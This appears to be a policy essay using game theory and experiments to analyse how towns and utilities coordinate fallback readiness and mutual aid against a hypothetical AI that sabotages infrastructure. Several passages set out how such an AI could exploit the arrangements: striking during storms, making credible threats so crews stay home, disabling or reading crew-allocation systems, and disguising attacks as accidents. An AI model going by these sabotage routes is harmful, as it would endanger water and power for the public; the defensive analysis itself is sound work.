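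With ten airlines, screening is still worth 180.9 when nobody else does it, because a bomb can destroy only one plane. A subsidy of just over 4 would persuade all ten to screen. But a computer virus can infect every machine on a network. With the same probabilities, protecting one of ten computers is worth only about 77 if the others are unprotected, and protecting one of 50 is worth about 1.

One institution's neglect can make another's fallback preparations more or less valuable, depending on what they are. Suppose a town trains its staff to run electric pumps by hand, but its power company has no fallback. The training is useless while the power is off, so the power company's neglect makes it less valuable. The same neglect would make a generator more valuable to the town.

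Chan, Ceyko and Ortiz (2012), in *Interdependent Defense Games*, added a deliberate attacker to the airline model and let protection stop some of the harm that arrives from others. For given risks, their cost formula implies that protection is worth

L × [p + (s − p) × r],

where L is the loss, p is the chance that trouble starts at home, r is the chance that it arrives from others, and s is the share of arriving trouble that the protection stops. Other members' neglect raises r. This discourages investment only if s is smaller than p. In the example with two airlines, screening that also stopped half of the bombs arriving from the other airline would be worth 230 if that airline did nothing, compared with 200 if it screened.

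The discouraging effect is therefore weaker for fallback than for luggage screening, if the fallback also works when the trouble starts elsewhere. The effect is strongest for narrow preparations, such as a drill that assumes the electricity and phones still work.

### Persuading one member to persuade the rest

Sometimes one member's change makes it worthwhile for everyone else to change too, which economists call *tipping*. *You Only Die Once* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2003) gives an example with three members of a computer network. They could be, for instance, two towns and a maintenance contractor that can log in to both.

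An infection costs each member 1,000. Each unprotected town has a 10% chance of starting one that reaches every member, and the unprotected contractor has a 50% chance. Protection costs each town 85 and stops only infections that would start in that town.

| Who else has protection | Value of protection to a town |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 45 |
| The other town | 50 |
| The contractor | 90 |
| Both | 100 |

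Both towns will pay 85, but only once the contractor has protection. If one town's cost were 95 instead, that town would wait for the other to pay before paying itself. Heal and Kunreuther call this a cascade.

The towns may have to pay the contractor to go first. Suppose that protection costs the contractor 600 and saves it at most 500. It will refuse, and each town can expect to lose 595. If everyone had protection, each town would lose only the 85 it paid, which is 510 less. The towns could each give the contractor slightly more than 50 and still be far better off.

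When each institution is equally likely to pass harm to any of the others, the ones to persuade first are those that pass on the most harm. *Modeling interdependent risks* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2007) adds that the smallest group able to tip the rest is also the cheapest group that can do so. A campaign to raise readiness might therefore do better to start with a shared contractor than with the least-ready town.

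Tipping doesn't work on a member whose costs are too high. If protection cost one of the towns 120, that town would refuse even after everyone else had acted, because protection would save it only 100. Like Varian's high-cost member, the town may be the small utility an AI would look for.

An attacker that chooses its targets may make tipping easier. In the version of Heal and Kunreuther's model with such an attacker, each airline that starts screening makes the remaining airlines more likely targets, which gives them another reason to screen.

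### Racing not to be last

*Security investment (failures) in five economic environments* (Grossklags, Christin and Chuang, 2008) calls the extreme case the *weakest-target game*, in which the attacker always defeats the least protected member and leaves those with better protection unharmed.

Suppose five towns each hold four drills a year. Any one of them could escape attack by holding a fifth, so the others would follow. Eventually one town would find the drills too expensive and give up, and the rest could then cut back to just above its level. No fixed set of choices is stable, so the only equilibrium is for towns to choose their effort at random, so that nobody can predict which will be least prepared. If enough protection can stop the attack, full protection by every town can be stable, but only if it costs no more than forgoing it.

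That alternative is *self-insurance*, which reduces the loss from a successful attack rather than the chance of one. Backups are an example, and fallback readiness is mostly self-insurance. Suppose full self-insurance costs half the weakest member's expected loss. In the random equilibrium, each member's chance of buying it is as follows.

| Members | Chance that a given member buys full self-insurance |
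|---|---|
| 2 | 50% |
| 5 | 16% |
| 20 | 3.6% |
| 100 | 0.7% |

In a large group, towns would rather gamble on not being the least protected than pay to cope with an attack. This result assumes that the attacker considers only protection. If an AI could also judge how long each town could run by hand, towns would compete on how long they could do so as well.

The race makes sense only if the attacker spares somebody. In *Blue versus Red*, Fultz and Grossklags let the attacker choose how many members to attack. When one level of defence decides the outcome for the whole network, the attacker strikes either everyone or nobody. Its gain grows in proportion to the number of targets, but its chance of a penalty rises more and more slowly. If the attacker has a 5% chance of being caught on each attack, going from 20 targets to 40 doubles its gain but raises its chance of a penalty only from 64%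 to 87%.

### Too little or too much on a power grid

*Multidefender Security Games* (Lou, Smith and Vorobeychik, 2015) models an attacker who sees the defences and strikes one target. When the targets are independent, their owners tend to overspend, as they do in Bier's model. Suppose 20 towns can each buy full protection for 20, and a successful attack would cost its victim 100. Every town buys protection to avoid being the weakest, so together they spend 400 to prevent a loss of 100. If the attacker could hit all 20 towns, the same 400 would prevent a loss of 2,000 and be worth spending.

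Lou and colleagues then modeled failures that spread from site to site. They used a computer search to approximate equilibria on artificial networks of 64 sites and on parts of three real power networks, varying the number of owners and the chance that a failure would pass along each connection.

On the artificial networks, owners spent too much on defence when each had only one site and failures rarely spread. When failures spread easily, they spent far too little if there were a moderate number of owners, but close to the best amount if every site had its own owner. Single-site owners have a stronger motive to push attacks away, because an owner with several sites may only push an attack onto another of its own. The extra spending from that motive offset the owners' neglect of their neighbours.

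The power networks gave more reassuring results, with outcomes close to the best possible for most numbers of owners. When there were many owners, the main problem was overspending, even if failures spread fairly easily. But in an example with four owners and a 70% chance of failure passing along each connection, the owners spent too little. The sites that most needed protection were near the centre, where the benefits of protecting them were divided among different owners.

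These results assume that the attacker strikes once and that owners expect it to compare them. American water utilities have thousands of separate owners and few physical connections to one another, so the model would predict overspending, but inspectors have found basic precautions missing. Most small towns have probably never thought of themselves as competing to avoid an attacker's attention, and some couldn't afford to compete.

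Owners may also misjudge the odds. *Behavioral and Game-Theoretic Security Investments in Interdependent Systems Modeled by Attack Graphs* (Abdallah, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2020) builds on evidence that people overestimate small probabilities and underestimate large ones. Under the paper's formula, an owner with a strong bias would treat a 1% risk as 12% and a 90% risk as 72%. The paper shows that such owners can divide a security budget in ways that make their own sites easier to attack.

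### What people do in the laboratory

The weakest-link rule has several equilibria, and experiments can show which one people reach. The best-known experiment put people in groups of 14 to 16 (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990, *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*). *When and Why?* (Devetag and Ortmann, 2006) reviews it and later work.

Each player secretly chose an effort from 1 to 7. In each round, players earned $1.30 each if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 each if everyone chose 1. A player who chose 7 when somebody else chose 1 earned only $0.10. Over ten rounds, the groups quickly fell to the lowest effort.

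The payoffs help explain why. If the others will each choose either 7 or 1, choosing 7 pays more on average than choosing 1 only if the chance that they all choose 7 is above 50%. A player in a pair therefore has to be just over 50% sure of one person, while a player in a group of 16 has to be more than 95% sure of each of the other 15, assuming they choose independently. Pairs who stayed together did reach the highest effort, but players who kept changing partners did not.

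When van Huyck and colleagues removed the cost of exceeding the group's lowest effort, players soon moved to high efforts. Their efforts fell again once the cost returned. A grant that paid for only one year of drills might similarly have little lasting effect.

Other changes worked better:

- **Bonuses.** Brandts and Cooper raised the reward for high effort in groups of four that had settled at a low level, and many recovered. Lowering the reward again later had little effect.
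- **Communication.** Blume and Ortmann let players in groups of nine announce their intended effort before choosing. The messages were free and not binding, but groups quickly moved to the highest effort.
- **Entry fees.** Cachon and Camerer charged players to take part, which overcame the failure. People seem to expect that anyone who pays will then avoid a choice that guarantees a loss.
- **Slow growth.** Weber, in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*, started with pairs and added people who knew the group's history. Some groups grew to 12 and still coordinated well, which groups that started large did not do.
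- **Choice of partners.** Yang, Xu and colleagues (2017), in *Efficient Large-Size Coordination via Voluntary Group Formation*, let people leave groups and let groups merge. Large groups with high effort came to prevail in most of their experimental communities.

Devetag and Ortmann conclude that coordination failure is probably the exception, both in the laboratory and outside it. That seems too hopeful for fallback readiness, because every player in these experiments was able to choose the highest effort and would gain if everyone chose it. Talking can give a town confidence in its neighbours, but a town without the money for a second operator still can't hire one.

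Choosing partners also works less well when the excluded institution remains connected to everyone else. Hospitals can refuse to run joint drills with a careless water utility, but they still need its water.

### Who joins the real groups

Many American sectors have an information sharing and analysis centre, which collects warnings about attacks and passes them to its members. One member that spots an attack can help all the others, so warnings depend more on the members that put in the most effort than on those that put in the least. A warning may give a utility time to disconnect its controllers, but the utility still needs someone who can run the plant without them.

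The least-ready institutions are often the least involved in these centres. WaterISAC, the water sector's centre, relies largely on members' dues. Its members include many large utilities but only a small share of the country's community water systems. MS-ISAC, the centre for state and local governments, had roughly 18,000 members while it received federal funding. That funding ended on 30 September 2025, and by the start of 2026 the centre was charging for membership.

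A fee may show commitment, as it did in the laboratory, but it can also keep out a town that can't afford it. The electricity sector's centre avoids much of this problem. NERC runs it and funds it through charges on the companies that supply electricity, so a small utility doesn't have to pay for a separate subscription.

NERC's centre also organises GridEx, a voluntary exercise held every two years in which companies and governments respond to a simulated attack on the grid. About 250 organisations and 15,000 people took part in November 2023, and NERC held the next one in November 2025. The United States has about 3,000 electric utilities, so more than nine in ten did not take part as separate organisations in 2023. The participants probably serve a much larger share of customers, and that share matters more than the share of utilities if an AI would attack the most consequential target.

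GridEx lets people practice making decisions and communicating with one another, both of which help groups coordinate. But like a tabletop drill, it can't show whether a company's crews could operate real equipment by hand for a week.

An association could put more pressure on its members without any new law. Kunreuther and Heal suggest that the airlines' trade association could require screening and let members refuse bags from airlines that don't comply. Towns could agree to hire only maintenance contractors that pass a yearly recovery test. This would work best on a contractor that needs the towns' business, but would do little about a neighbouring utility that the towns can't replace.

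### Should anyone publish the scores?

Institutions need some information about one another to coordinate. A town is more likely to pay for drills if it can see that its contractor and neighbours have done their part. In Devetag and Ortmann's review, showing players everyone's choices seemed to help small groups coordinate, though not in every experiment. Publishing readiness scores might also embarrass a negligent owner into acting.

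But a list of scores would also show an AI where to strike. Kunreuther and Heal compare announced and hidden burglar alarms. A sign announcing an alarm sends burglars to other houses. If burglars can't tell which houses have alarms, each alarm makes the whole neighbourhood riskier for them. However, owners have less reason to buy a hidden alarm. Kunreuther and Heal cite a study of a hidden tracking device for stolen cars, which found that buyers received less than 10% of the device's total benefit to society.

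Keeping secret which institutions are ready can deter a cautious attacker. Suppose that 400 of 1,000 utilities are ready, and that an AI gains 10 from striking an unready one but loses 20 from striking a ready one, because the failure exposes it. If the AI can't tell them apart, a strike loses it 2 on average, so it holds back. If somebody publishes the list of ready utilities, it can pick one of the 600 unready ones and gain 10. With these payoffs, secrecy deters the AI whenever more than a third of the utilities are ready.

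A regulator could publish the number of utilities that pass a test without naming them, and tell each utility its own result privately. Voters would then know how serious the problem was, although they couldn't tell whether their own town had failed. Publishing only the names of those that passed would be a mistake, because anyone with a list of all utilities could work out which ones had failed.

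Neighbouring institutions that depend on one another need more detail about each other's fallbacks, and they could exchange it directly. A hospital has to know how long its water supplier can run by hand, but it doesn't need that figure for every utility in the country. A national database would be more convenient, but it would also be far more useful to an AI that broke into it or already managed the sharing centre's records.

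## Can mutual aid protect the least-ready institution?

A town that can't afford a second operator may still be able to borrow one from its neighbours. If they have promised to send staff, an AI that stops the town's plant has to outlast their readiness as well as the town's. Mutual aid can therefore replace the weakest-link rule with something closer to a threshold rule, where the AI has to cause more failures at once than the group can cover.

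### Twenty utilities with one spare crew each

Suppose 20 utilities each have one crew to lend, running a stricken utility by hand takes four crews, and a stricken utility lends none. If four utilities fail at once, they need 16 crews, exactly what the other 16 utilities can supply. If five fail, they need 20 crews and only 15 are free. In general, *n* utilities can cover n/(c + 1) failures, rounded down, if each failure takes *c* crews.

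Fifteen crews can fully staff only three plants. If five utilities fail, two of them will have too few people, and if eight fail, five of them will be short-staffed.

Suppose the AI attacks every utility once and each attack has an independent 10% chance of stopping its target. Without aid, there is an 88% chance that at least one town loses service. With the pool, a town loses service only if five or more utilities fail, which has about a 4% chance of happening.

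A storm makes the pool smaller, because utilities with damage of their own have no crews to spare.

| Utilities too busy to lend | Crews in the pool | Failures it can cover | Chance that the attacks cause more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 4 | 4% |
| 5 | 15 | 3 | 13% |
| 10 | 10 | 2 | 32% |
| 15 | 5 | 1 | 61% |

The AI would need only a weather forecast to exploit this. If it can make outages last, it can also cause the failures one at a time, because the first utility will still need its borrowed crews when the fifth fails.

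Mutual aid can prevent a loss of service only if a utility's own fallback lasts until the crews arrive. If crews take three days to reach a plant, a utility with two days of fallback loses a day of service, while one with nine days loses none. A minimum standard could require each member to have enough fallback to last until its neighbours' crews arrive, which would cost much less than requiring weeks of independent operation.

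### What existing schemes have handled

Utilities and governments already run several schemes of this kind.

| Scheme | Who can draw on it | Duty to help | Largest known use |
|---|---|---|---|
| US storm assistance | Investor-owned electric companies, in six regional groups | "When possible" | Superstorm Sandy, 2012 |
| Cyber Mutual Assistance | More than 190 US electricity and gas organisations | None | No known figures |
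| Water and Wastewater Agency Response Networks | Utilities that sign their state's agreement | None | Hurricanes, including Katrina in 2005 |
| Spare Transformer Equipment Program | About 50 owners of transmission lines | Binding after certain attacks | No known use |
| EU Cybersecurity Reserve | EU countries and institutions, Moldova, Ukraine | Private firms under contract | One incident in 2025 |

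Mutual aid after storms has the longest record. After Sandy, 67,000 workers from 80 utilities helped restore power within two weeks to 99% of the customers who could receive it, according to the Department of Energy (2013). A second storm arrived during the repairs, cut off another 150,000 customers and prolonged the recovery.

Hurricane Sandy involved every regional mutual aid group, and the industry had no national plan for dividing the crews. Edison Electric Institute's *Understanding the Electric Power Industry's Response and Restoration Process* explains that companies can now declare a National Response Event, which puts all available crews into one pool. *Historic Storms, Historic Responses* (Bonenberger, 2018) lists competition between regions for crews as one reason to declare such an event. An AI that struck many regions at once would cause this competition.

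The largest effort since Sandy followed Winter Storm Fern in January 2026. T&D World's *Two Weeks After Fern* (2026) reports that more than 65,000 workers from at least 44 states took part and that outages peaked at just over a million customers. Nearly 750,000 customers had their power back by 29 January, four days after the ice reached Nashville, according to Edison Electric Institute's *Close Industry-Government Coordination Supporting Around-the-Clock Restoration Efforts* (2026).

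The longest American power recovery followed Hurricane Maria, which hit Puerto Rico in September 2017. The island's bankrupt utility hired private contractors and didn't ask mainland utilities for mutual aid until about six weeks after the storm. The last customers waited around 11 months for power.

Through Cyber Mutual Assistance, electric and gas utilities help each other restore computer systems. The Electricity Subsector Coordinating Council, through which the industry's chief executives work with the federal government, says the programme's members serve more than 85% of American electricity and gas customers. But most of the country's roughly 3,000 electric utilities must be outside the programme. Joining is free, and members that receive emergency help reimburse the others' costs, according to the American Public Power Association. The council's account doesn't include the number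 of activations. A plant would still need its own people to keep it running until its computer systems were restored.

Water utilities have response networks in nearly every state. California utilities founded the first after the 1989 Loma Prieta earthquake, and Florida's network sent crews to Mississippi after Katrina. Because the networks are organized by state, figures on membership and activations are scattered.

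Jackson, Mississippi, is a closer match for a plant without enough operators. Its main treatment plant failed in August 2022, and about 150,000 people lost reliable water. Other states sent operators and maintenance workers under a separate agreement between state governments. Since one city's plant needed help from several states, four crews per plant may be too few for large utilities.

The transformer programme is unusual because it binds its members. They must keep spare transformers, which can take years to replace, and sell them to members that need them. But the duty to sell applies only if a terrorist attack disables a substation and the president declares an emergency. An AI that made its attack look like an accident might not trigger it.

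A spare transformer also has to suit the site that needs it, and large transformers are often built for one place. In a 2012 test, a US government project moved three transformers from St Louis to Houston and had them working in less than a week, but engineers had designed those three to be easy to move and to suit many sites.

The EU Cybersecurity Reserve pays private firms to respond to attacks, so governments don't have to lend their own specialists. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, runs it with a budget of €36 million (ENISA, *EU Cybersecurity Reserve*). It became fully operational only at the start of 2026. ENISA supported the response to four incidents in 2025, three of them under an older programme (ENISA, *Consolidated Annual Activity Report 2025*, 2026). The fourth may have been in Moldova, where the Reserve was active from September 2025 (ENISA, *Is any non-EU country eligible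 to receive support*). Ukraine joined in June 2026 (European Commission, *EU provides cyber support to Ukraine against major attacks*, 2026).

None of the five schemes seems to have dealt with real, deliberate attacks on many members at once. The water attacks of July 2026 might have been a test, but most of the Minnesota utilities kept running by hand and probably needed little help from outside crews.

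The EU has rehearsed such an event. ENISA's *Cyber Europe 2026* (2026) describes a two-day exercise in June with more than 5,000 participants, in which simulated attacks hit ports and railways across Europe simultaneously. Players had to follow the procedure for calling in the Reserve. The exercise can show whether officials know whom to contact, but not whether the contractors have enough specialists to help a dozen countries at once.

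Ukraine's electricity grid is a real case of such aid outside these schemes. Russia has repeatedly struck many sites at once with missiles and drones since October 2022, and foreign governments and companies have sent thousands of generators and transformers. That aid has helped Ukraine keep repairing its grid. But most of the donors were far from the missiles, and an AI attacking over the internet could reach the donors too.

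### Why borrowed crews may help less after an attack

Visiting workers take time to learn an unfamiliar system. Nashville Electric Service told customers after Fern that line workers had to be qualified, trained on its system and familiar with its safety rules before they could join the repairs. Poles and wires are fairly standard, but each water plant has its own arrangement of pumps, valves and chemicals. HPPR reported that Brad Mears, who runs an association of city utilities in Kansas, told lawmakers that each utility needs to know how to run its own system manually. If unfamiliar crews worked at half the usual pace, each failure would take eight crews and the pool of 20 could cover only two failures.

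Practising at one another's plants would help, but each crew could cover only the plants where it had trained. Suppose the 20 utilities form a ring, and each plant trains the crews of the next four utilities. If the AI stops a plant and one of those four neighbours, the first plant has only three trained crews left, one fewer than it needs. Two well-chosen failures would then be too many for a pool that could otherwise have covered four. Training eight neighbouring crews at each plant would let the pool cover any two failures, but it would take twice as many visits.

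The least-ready institution may also be the least able to use help. Winter Storm Fern cut off power to just under half of Nashville's electric customers, and the utility took about 12 days to restore it, according to PA Consulting's *Winter Storm Fern After Action Review for Nashville Electric Service*. Axios' *Nashville Electric Service's tech slowed down ice storm response, report finds* (2026) reports that the ice did a great deal of damage, but also that the utility arranged outside help late because it lacked an adequate way to predict the damage. An official told NewsChannel 5 that the utility had never had to absorb so many outside workers.

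Nashville's utility is large and had days of warning, but a small town might have no warning of an AI attack. If the town's only operator had retired, nobody could show visiting crews which valves to open.

Small utilities may also have to search harder for help. During Fern, some line workers at the public utility in Yazoo City, Mississippi, worked more than 24 hours without a break. Its managers joined several calls with state and national aid groups before securing crews from two other utilities, according to the American Public Power Association.

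Utilities tend to hold back crews they might need at home. American Electric Power, which serves 11 states, kept its crews local until Hurricane Sandy had passed, so it couldn't answer an early request from New York, according to Claims Journal's *Utilities Lack Personnel to Handle Next Storm* (2013). In a review of the response to Hurricane Irene in Rhode Island, Booth (2012) found that the utility's usual helpers were repairing their own systems or had already promised their crews to utilities further south. Eversource, a New England utility, says it always keeps enough crews at home when it helps others.

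This caution is reasonable, and an AI could exploit it. Suppose a utility would suffer 100 units of harm if it were hit while its spare crew was away. If a storm has passed and the chance of another that week is 1%, the expected harm from lending the crew is 1 unit. But if an AI has just stopped four of the 20 utilities and the other 16 expect it to stop four more next week, each faces a 25% chance of being hit, and the expected harm rises to 25 units. The AI might not need to strike again, because a believable threat could keep most of the crews at home.

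Members also need a way to call for help. Bonenberger's presentation mentions a program that electric companies use to allocate staff in an emergency. An AI that disabled this program, or the phone network, could delay the crews without attacking another power station. If it could read the program's records instead, it could identify the utilities that had just sent their crews away. The Electricity Subsector Coordinating Council has a working group on emergency communications, and a small utility could at least keep its neighbours' radio frequencies and meeting places on paper.

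If an attack on a shared supplier stopped all 20 utilities, none would have crews free to help the others. Mutual aid therefore protects much better against an adversary that attacks weak institutions one at a time than against one that attacks something they all share.

### A contract to share the losses

Members can promise one another money as well as staff. In *Defending Multiple Terrorist Targets* (*KDI Journal of Economic Policy*), Lee asks whether such promises can correct the incentive to push an attack onto somebody else. In his model, an attacker decides whether to start an operation, and several identical targets choose their protection without knowing the attacker's decision. If the attacker goes ahead, it strikes the weakest target.

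As in the weakest-target game, the targets choose their protection at random, and together they spend too much. If they could coordinate, they would all choose the same level and spend less. They would do better still if they could commit to stronger protection in advance, because the attacker would then be less likely to start.

A contract requiring the right amount of protection would work if a court could measure protection. Lee assumes that a court can't, since protection includes effort as well as spending. He therefore considers contracts in which payments depend only on whom the attacker strikes and whether the attack succeeds.

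Suppose there are four towns, a successful attack causes its victim a loss of 100, and each town can repel half of the attacks on it. The simplest contract splits the loss equally. A second contract, of the kind Lee recommends, also rewards a town for repelling an attack.

| | No contract | Equal sharing | Sharing with a reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked town, if the attack succeeds | −100 | −25 | −40 |
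| Attacked town, if the attack fails | 0 | 0 | +15 |
| Each other town, if the attack succeeds | 0 | −25 | −20 |
| Each other town, if the attack fails | 0 | 0 | −5 |

Under either contract, once an attack begins, each of the four towns expects to lose 12.5, whether or not it is the one attacked. No town gains by diverting the attack, so the race stops. But with equal sharing, a town is only 25 better off if it repels the attack than if it fails, which is enough to support the coordinated level of protection but not the higher level that would discourage the attacker. The reward raises this difference to 55.

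Lee proves that a contract of the second kind can restore the best level, provided a court can tell which target a failed attack was meant for. If police discover a plot early, the court may be unable to tell, and then no contract whose payments balance can reach the best level.

Applying this result to an AI requires assuming that it compares the towns' readiness and attacks the least ready one. Fallback may make it easier to verify which town an AI attacked, since everybody can see staff keeping the water running after it disables their controllers. But an intruder that looks around and leaves may give no sign of what it intended, and a dishonest town could fake an attack to collect the reward.

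A member would also be tempted to leave, because it could avoid both the attack and the payments by protecting itself slightly better than the others. Lee therefore thinks a contract needs either a penalty for leaving or a government that makes membership compulsory, which is easier to arrange for towns within one country than for independent states.

The model also allows only one strike. If the AI stopped all four towns, each would lose 100 and none would have anything left to compensate the others. Even after a single strike, money can pay for repairs and bottled water but can't immediately provide an operator who knows the plant.

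### Does promised help make members careless?

A town that expects its neighbours to rescue it has less reason to prepare. Suppose an unprepared town can expect to lose 10 a year from outages, and a yearly drill costing 4 would halve this loss. Without aid, the drill would be worthwhile because it would save 5. If aid would halve whatever loss remains, the drill would save the town only 2.5, which is less than it costs.

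| Yearly cost to the town | Without the drill | With the drill | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 10 | 9 | Drill |
| Aid for everyone | 5 | 6.5 | No drill |
| Aid only for towns that drill | 10 | 6.5 | Drill |

If towns can get aid whether or not they drill, the drill isn't worth its cost, because the town still pays for all of it while its neighbours' help has already removed half of the benefit. If only towns that drill can get aid, the drill saves 3.5 a year after its cost, compared with 1 when there is no aid.

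Careless members can also shrink the pool, because each member trains the crews it lends. If ten of the 20 utilities stopped keeping a spare crew, the group could cover only two failures, the same number as when a storm keeps ten crews busy.

The effect is probably smaller in practice than in the table. American utilities usually have to reimburse the companies that help them, aid takes time to arrive, and managers still have to answer for the outage. State lawmakers called for a change of leadership at Nashville's utility even though thousands of outside workers had helped it. But nobody seems to have measured how much promised aid reduces a utility's own preparation. A small town with one overworked operator might drop its drills whether or not it expected help.

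Conditions on aid are also hard to enforce once an emergency begins. Few neighbours would leave a hospital without water because the town had skipped a drill, and a town that knows this can ignore the rule. A surcharge would be more believable because crews could still come at once. In the example, if a town calls for help once every ten years on average, charging towns that skipped their drills more than 15 extra per call would make the drill worthwhile.

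Under the Cyber Solidarity Act, as published on EUR-Lex, a country must take all appropriate measures of its own to receive support from the EU's Reserve. If several countries ask at once, the criteria for deciding who comes first include what each has done for itself, the severity of the incident and the risk that it will spread. The Reserve has up to 48 hours to answer a request from an EU country, which is too long for a hospital without water.

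Countries outside the EU face a stricter test. They must report on their preparations before receiving help, and the European Commission then judges at least once a year whether they have taken adequate steps. The Commission found that Ukraine met the conditions, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission calls on EU Council to authorise support for Ukraine*. Because the EU decides who qualifies before an emergency, it can refuse more easily than it could during one.

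Utilities could do the same by drilling together. If each member had to run its plant by hand for a few hours every year while a neighbour's crew watched, the crew could confirm that the drill took place and get to know the plant. If a town couldn't afford the overtime, the other members could pay for it, much as they might compensate a high-cost member for meeting a minimum standard.
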